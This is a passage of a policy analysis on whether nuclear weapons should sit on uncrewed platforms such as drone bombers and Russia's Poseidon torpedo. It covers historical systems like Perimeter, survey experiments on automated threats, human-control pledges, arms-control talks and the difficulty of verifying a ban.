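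This is mostly an argument against slow weapons that cannot be recalled. Horowitz and colleagues acknowledge that it has less to do with automation than with other features of Poseidon. Putting a crew on the submarine that launches Poseidon would not change the weapon's journey time. A crew would help only if it kept the weapon aboard until leaders had made a final decision, and preferably until the submarine was much nearer the target.

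### The case for uncrewed platforms

Endurance is the clearest advantage. Horowitz and colleagues put the longest B-2 bomber missions at 40 hours, while uncrewed aircraft have flown for 80. They expect that a drone refuelled in the air could stay up for several days, until it ran short of engine lubricant or something broke. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, imagines bombers staying in the air for weeks or months and submarines at sea for years.

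One figure in the 2019 paper is misleading. It gives 64 days as the endurance record for an aircraft that can refuel, but a footnote identifies the aircraft as a Cessna 172 flown in 1958. The flight shows that a simple aircraft can stay airborne for two months, but because two pilots were aboard, it is not evidence that removing the crew makes this possible. A solar-powered drone, the Airbus Zephyr, also flew for 64 days in 2022, but it can carry only a very light load.

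Long patrols could make nuclear forces harder to destroy, since an attack on an air base would miss the drones already in the air. A government could also keep drones near a crisis for longer than crewed bombers, as a signal of resolve. Kahn adds that designers could give uncrewed systems more range and make them better at surviving enemy defences. Serim (2025), in *Drone Technology and the Future of Nuclear Weapons*, also argues that drones with AI could help nuclear forces get past air defences. She does not test this claim, and she warns that such drones are vulnerable to electronic warfare and cyberattack.

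For a poorer nuclear state, drones might cost less than crewed bombers and fly farther. But Horowitz and colleagues expect cheap drones to be easier to shoot down, which would weaken the main reason for buying them. A state with missile submarines that can stay hidden would gain less from drones.

The case for putting nuclear weapons on uncrewed platforms is strongest when a government would otherwise adopt a more dangerous plan. A government that expected to lose its missiles in a surprise attack might plan to fire them as soon as its radars reported one, or allow field commanders to fire without asking. If it had nuclear-armed drones in the air, it could wait to find out whether the warning was real and call the drones home after a false alarm. It could not call back a ballistic missile. Horowitz accepts that uncrewed platforms might strengthen stability by making retaliation more reliable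 for countries with few nuclear weapons. But this benefit depends on the same communication links and software that could fail on patrol.

### Insecure arsenals and Perimeter

A state that trusts its ability to retaliate has little to gain from automation and would still risk an accident. An insecure state may see failing to respond to a real attack as a greater danger than an accident, so Horowitz and colleagues expect it to take more risks. Horowitz repeated the prediction in 2026 for AI in nuclear forces generally.

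The best historical example is Perimeter, a Soviet system often called "Dead Hand". Officers could reportedly switch it on during a crisis. Sensors would then monitor for the light, radiation, shaking and pressure of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If they detected an explosion, the system would check whether it could still reach the General Staff, the military's high command. If it received no signal from them for a set period, somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour, it would pass the authority to launch to duty officers in a bunker. They could fire rockets that would fly over the country, transmitting launch codes to the missile silos.

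Accounts differ on how automatic Perimeter was, and some former officials said the Soviet Union never put it into service. Depp and Scharre report that senior Russian officials called it "combat ready" in 2011 and said in 2018 that it had been improved. In most accounts, a person made the final decision, so Perimeter was not a fully automatic doomsday machine.

Moscow did not tell Washington about the system, which makes little sense if the purpose was to deter an attack. According to former Soviet officers, it was meant to calm Soviet leaders, who could wait out an ambiguous warning if they knew that retaliation would follow even if they were killed. A government might want armed drones on patrol for the same reason.

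One case cannot establish the hypothesis, and Horowitz says there is not yet enough evidence to settle how AI will affect stability. Leaders who fear a coup could prefer machines to officers they distrust, but they could also refuse to let nuclear weapons leave their bases. Horowitz argues that most countries will avoid uncrewed nuclear platforms if they expect to lose control over them, but he concedes that Russia is a large exception.

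Poseidon fits the hypothesis to the extent that Russian leaders fear American missile defences. Even so, Horowitz and colleagues think it adds little to Russia's deterrent. It cannot reach inland command centres, missile bases or cities, so Russia would still need its missiles to threaten them. A very large warhead would also be a poor choice for a limited strike meant to persuade an enemy to stop fighting, because it would invite a similar reply. The weapon might matter more against ships, or for a country whose enemy's important targets are mostly on the coast.

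### Do automated threats work better?

A state might also deliberately reduce human control to frighten an opponent. It is hard to threaten a nuclear-armed country convincingly, because carrying out the threat would invite retaliation. A leader who had handed the decision to a computer could claim to be unable to back down. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) tested this idea in three survey experiments in Britain.

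Respondents read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Vladimir Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. They then read a version in which he explicitly threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did so. In some versions Putin would decide whether to launch, and in others a computer would launch automatically when Russian sensors detected NATO's attack. Two of the surveys covered the public, with about 800 respondents in 2023 and about 1,060 in 2024. The third, in October 2024, covered 117 members of parliament, who each read both versions in random order.

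In their August 2026 summary, Schwartz and Horowitz report that members of the public were over 13 percentage points more likely to believe that Russia would carry out the automated threat. The MPs were nine points less likely to support defying it. But the findings do not fit together neatly:

- MPs did not find the automated threat significantly more believable. On average they put the chance of a Russian nuclear strike at about 39 per cent in both versions.
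- In the 2024 public survey, automation made the threat more believable but did not significantly reduce people's willingness to defy it.
- The public in the first survey thought that automation made an accidental launch more likely, while the MPs saw no significant difference.

The two researchers suggest that MPs may have been less certain of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or may have thought that backing down would be easier to explain to voters. They call the effects "meaningful but modest". The real effect could well be smaller, because respondents were told that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. An actual government would struggle to prove that its system was on and would have a reason to bluff.

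The experiment tested automated launch. Respondents learned who or what would decide to fire, but not whether the launch platform would have a crew. An armed drone on patrol might still frighten an opponent because its owner could lose control of it, but this experiment provides no evidence either way.

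## Could the United States, Russia and China agree to a ban and check it?

The three governments are unlikely to agree to a ban soon, and they could only partly verify one. They are not negotiating over nuclear arms, and Russia is close to deploying Poseidon, which a strict ban would cover. An inspector could recognise a drone bomber with no cockpit, but could not tell whether an optionally crewed bomber would carry a crew on its next flight. A unilateral American promise would avoid most of these problems because it would not require the other governments' agreement or inspections.

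### Promises about human decisions

The Biden administration made the main American pledge in its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, promising to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026). The United States, Britain and France had made a similar promise that summer in a paper for the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

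These promises concern decisions, and none of them requires anyone to be aboard the vehicle that carries the weapon. Suppose the US Air Force sent up a B-21 with nuclear bombs and no crew. If the president ordered a strike, officers on the ground confirmed the order and unlocked the bombs, and a pilot at a console released them, the flight would satisfy the 2022 pledge because people made and carried out the decision. But it would have broken the ban as soon as the aircraft took off. A state that let a computer fire missiles from silos would break the pledge but comply with the ban. The 2021 CNAS report lists human control over nuclear launch decisions and a ban on nuclear weapons on uncrewed platforms as separate measures.

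The pledges also leave the meaning of human control open to dispute. SIPRI notes that the United States refers to human control over nuclear decisions, but only to human judgement over the use of force with conventional weapons. A B-21 can carry both kinds of weapon, so the standard that applied to it would depend on which kind it was carrying.

Congress put a version of the pledge into the defence act for fiscal year 2025, which made it US policy that AI must not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a presidential order to use nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* quotes the clause and reports that the Trump administration reaffirmed the policy in May 2026. A remote pilot's command would presumably count as a positive human action.

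More recent American measures concern authority over weapons in general. President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons so that the use of AI follows the chain of command, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn't know that yet* (2026). *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, June 2026) reported that Senator Mark Kelly had added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in charge of lethal force. A remotely piloted nuclear bomber could meet both requirements.

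Russia was not a party to the 2022 statement or the Lima understanding. Under its published doctrine, only the president can decide to use nuclear weapons, but the doctrine does not expressly rule out automation. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly passed, by a large majority, a non-binding resolution that called for human control over nuclear command systems using AI. Russia voted against it. The United States did too, but repeated its own pledge six months later, so voting against the resolution is weak evidence of what a government intends to build.

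The 2026 NPT review conference ended in May without an agreed outcome document, even though its chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles, Perry World House reports. The members therefore made no joint commitment on AI and nuclear weapons.

### Talks since New START expired

Before New START expired in February 2026, Vladimir Putin offered to keep respecting its main limits while the two sides negotiated a replacement. Donald Trump turned him down, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a "new era" of arms control that would include China. Daryl Kimball, who recounts this in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), writes that no negotiations with either country have followed. In August a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals under present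 conditions.

For a few days in November 2026, AI looked like the subject all three countries might agree on. Negotiators preparing a summit in Shenzhen had dropped Ukraine and North Korea from the agenda and were discussing limits on AI in nuclear command, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed in The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026). Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said that Russia was also ready to discuss nuclear disarmament but that China opposed putting it on the agenda, according to Kommersant's *SCMP узнала о переговорах Китая, России и США насчет ИИ* (2026).

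In their declaration of 19 November, Xi, Putin and Trump promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, according to Xinhua's *Full text* (2026). The declaration sets no date for the dialogue and does not mention AI. Putin said it had no ambitious goals, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The next day the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, told reporters that there were no grounds for expecting formal talks, either with the United States alone or with the United States and China. But he said the summit might bring a detailed discussion closer, Kommersant reported.

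If the dialogue does begin, a ban on uncrewed platforms would be easier to raise than reductions, because the CNAS ban would not require the United States or China to give up a weapon it has. Trump told Fox News that when he asks China to stop building nuclear weapons, the Chinese ask whether he will give up 2,000 of his, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Beijing has traditionally refused arms control until the United States and Russia make deep cuts, though Xi did not repeat that condition in Shenzhen. But American and Chinese officials last met to discuss nuclear arms control in November 2023, and China declined to continue because of American arms transfers to Taiwan.

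Perry World House thinks there is more room for agreement on AI than on other nuclear subjects. It argues that armed forces adopt AI slowly, so their practices will stay unsettled for years and an agreement reached now could influence them. That reasoning applies better to drone bombers, which nobody has built for nuclear use, than to Poseidon.

### Poseidon and the "new kinds" clause

New START limited intercontinental ballistic missiles, submarine-launched ballistic missiles and heavy bombers, along with their launchers and warheads. Poseidon is none of these, so Russia could have deployed any number without exceeding a limit. If either country believed that a new kind of strategic offensive arm was emerging, Article V let it raise the matter in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, which met to settle questions about the treaty. But the article gave neither country a veto, and the other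 country did not have to stop work while they talked.

American officials thought the clause could apply to Poseidon, but Russia disagreed. In 2019 Vladimir Leontyev, an arms-control official at the Russian foreign ministry, said that the new weapons that did not fly on ballistic trajectories had nothing to do with the treaty's categories. Bringing Poseidon under the limits would have required Russia's consent, which it never gave.

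Later proposals have not led to limits on Poseidon. When the Biden administration extended New START in 2021, it said it would seek a further agreement covering all Russian nuclear weapons, which would have included Poseidon, but those negotiations never started. Putin's later offer concerned only the treaty's existing limits, so it would not have restricted Poseidon. Kimball wants the five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT to freeze the size of their nuclear forces, "especially long-range missiles and bombers". Negotiators would have to name Poseidon to be sure that a freeze covered it.

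### What inspectors and satellites could see

Checking the ban means establishing whether a vehicle has a crew and whether it has a nuclear weapon. The first is easy for a bomber built only as a drone. Satellite photographs can show that it has no cockpit, and a visiting inspector could confirm this. Earlier treaties used the same approach. The SALT II agreement of 1979, for example, relied on visible differences between aircraft to tell which ones could carry out a particular mission.

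An inspector could see the seats and controls in an optionally crewed B-21, but could not tell whether two pilots would board before the next flight or whether the software would allow the aircraft to fly without them. The United States could invite observers to watch a crew board during a crisis, which would provide some reassurance, but only about that flight. It could also remove the equipment for uncrewed flight from aircraft with a nuclear role, but other countries would have to believe that mechanics could not quickly put it back.

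A dispute under New START suggests that a ban would be hard to verify. The United States converted 41 B-52H bombers to carry only conventional weapons, and so stopped counting them under the treaty. Russia complained that it could not confirm that the aircraft were unable to deliver nuclear weapons. Changes to the flight software of a secret stealth bomber would be much harder to demonstrate than these physical changes to old aircraft, which Russian inspectors could visit.

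Submarines present a similar problem. A satellite can measure a hull in port, but whether the vessel has a crew cannot be determined from its size, and a small uncrewed vessel can be kept under a roof. Hatches, a conning tower and sailors on the pier are better clues to a crew. Large missile hatches on an uncrewed vessel would be grounds for suspicion, but a nuclear torpedo inside the hull would not be visible from outside.

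Inspectors have to get close to a warhead to find it. Under New START, they could count the warheads on a selected missile and check for nuclear weapons on bombers at a base. They could also use radiation detectors to confirm that an object was non-nuclear, as the host had declared. In 1989 American and Soviet scientists tried detectors on a nuclear-armed cruise missile aboard the Soviet cruiser *Slava*. An instrument placed on the launch tube identified the warhead, and a Soviet helicopter detected its neutrons from tens of metres away. Shielding can weaken the radiation that detectors pick up. Seawater absorbs neutrons, so the helicopter's method would fail against a submerged vehicle. Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed.

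CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about agreements on uncrewed vehicles between the United States and China. Other countries can observe where a drone goes, how it behaves, how it is marked and sometimes which weapons it visibly carries. They cannot readily check whether it carries nuclear weapons, or whether a person or software is steering it. A ban on nuclear-armed drones would require them to check only for nuclear weapons, because it applies however the drone is steered.

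The report advises governments to concentrate on behaviour they can verify, because an unverifiable promise invites suspicion when trust is low. Yet it also recommends that neither the United States nor China use uncrewed ships, aircraft or undersea vessels "to carry, deploy, or employ nuclear weapons". Either country could suspend the other measures at any time, but not this one. The wording doesn't depend on whether a vehicle can return, so it might cover a weapon like Russia's Poseidon, although Russia would not be part of the agreement.

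China would probably resist intrusive inspections. According to CNAS, Beijing tends to think that verification favours the stronger side, partly because some Chinese experts believe the United States misused it against the Soviet Union. China also tends to want trust before inspections, while Western governments often see inspections as a way to build trust. It prefers arrangements among many countries to bilateral ones, so a ban open to all nuclear-armed states might suit it better than an American draft.

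### When a drone counted as a missile

Even with perfect inspections, governments could disagree about whether a ban covered a particular weapon. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional. It defined a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that flies by aerodynamic lift for most of its path, and it banned those that delivered weapons. Russia argued that American armed drones such as the Predator and Reaper fitted this description. They had no pilot, flew on wings, took off from the ground and fired weapons.

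The United States replied that a missile makes a one-way trip, while a drone takes off from a runway, returns and flies again. The distinction is sensible, but the treaty's definition did not include it. Its drafters had been thinking about cruise missiles, and long-range armed drones were not yet in service. Russia pressed the complaint while the United States was accusing it of testing a banned cruise missile, so bargaining was probably part of its motive. The two countries never settled the question, and the treaty ended in August 2019.

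The proposed ban depends on the distinction the United States drew then between drones and missiles. If Russia kept to its INF argument, it could call a nuclear drone bomber a kind of cruise missile and claim that the ban's exemption for missiles applied. A treaty could prevent this by defining "recoverable" and listing known systems by name, but future weapons would still cause disputes. The INF Treaty's commission shows that a forum for discussing disputes is not enough, so a ban would also need a procedure for resolving them.

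### Could a ban work without inspectors?

Horowitz and Scharre argued in 2021 that weak verification matters less to a state that wants crews for its own reasons. The United States seems to be such a state. Horowitz and Scharre also wrote that another country's cheating on the human-control pledge would do little harm, because most states would sign only if the pledge already matched their practice.

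That is less clearly true of a ban on platforms. A country that secretly put nuclear weapons on a few drones would gain a force that was harder to destroy, and everyone else would face a greater risk of accidents. But the United States would not need nuclear drones of its own in response, since its missile submarines could still retaliate. It would have reason to complain, and perhaps to improve its air and undersea defences, but its restraint would not be a mistake. This is a good argument for a unilateral American promise, but it is much less likely to persuade a government that wants the weapons.

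Their other argument, that states can more easily give up what they have not deployed, applied to both drone bombers and Poseidon in January 2021. It still applies to drone bombers. Poseidon is not yet on combat duty, but officers, shipyards and a navy base now depend on the programme, so giving it up would be much harder than in 2021. The argument now supports only a ban that exempts Poseidon.

There is some sign of Chinese interest in related measures. The 2021 report cites Zhou Bo, a senior colonel who called in 2020 for confidence-building measures with the United States, including on military AI. *Autonomy and International Stability* adds that Chinese military doctrine stresses "effective control" in a crisis, which gives Beijing a reason to avoid accidents. Neither is evidence that the Chinese government would accept a ban, and Beijing has taken no known public position on one.

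### The CNAS exercise and the 2025 report

CNAS tested measures for uncrewed vehicles in a tabletop exercise, a game in which experts play out a crisis. Thomas Shugart, a retired submarine commander, ran it with Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution. The scenario was set in the South China Sea six years in the future, according to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*. In the game, the United States sent an aircraft carrier group to support the Philippines against China, and both powers had large numbers of drones in the air, on the surface and under water. Shugart prepared options ranging from an American declaration to a detailed agreement with China.

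The players concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt the safety rules even if China refused them or broke its word. Shugart said that Washington would probably program its drones to follow such rules anyway, and that predictable American drones would remove one source of confusion. This matches the 2021 argument for acting alone but gives it only limited support, because a single game reflects its players' views and cannot show how Chinese leaders would respond.

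The reported result was about drones in general, and neither Breaking Defense nor Shugart's *Uncrewed but Confident* (2024) gives a finding on nuclear-armed ones. Shugart places the nuclear ban in the most ambitious of three stages, after a unilateral declaration and small changes to existing agreements. That order is odd if the ban involves as little sacrifice as the 2021 report suggests. The United States could include the ban in the opening declaration.

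Shugart also warns that such measures may fail in a full crisis, because both sides could find drones too useful to restrain. Losing a drone provokes less anger than losing a pilot, so governments can confront each other with drones at a lower risk of war. In March 2023 a Russian fighter struck and destroyed an American drone over the Black Sea, and the two countries did not start fighting. If some drones carried nuclear weapons and looked like the rest, shooting one down could mean attacking a nuclear force. A ban would help to keep drone clashes minor if both sides trusted each other to obey it, but poor verification makes that trust difficult.

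CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), which examines rivalry among the United States, China and Russia, focuses more on AI within nuclear forces than on whether platforms have crews. It judges the danger of any use of AI by the role humans play, whether the system could become a single point of failure, and whether AI favours attack or defence. Its summary recommends that the United States promote norms for the safe use of AI with nuclear arsenals, work out how and when to keep humans in the loop, and consult its allies. It also calls for a broad set of measures with China and Russia to reduce risk and manage crises, though it expects progress to be difficult. The summary's eight recommendations do not include a ban on uncrewed platforms, but a ban could fit under the one on norms.
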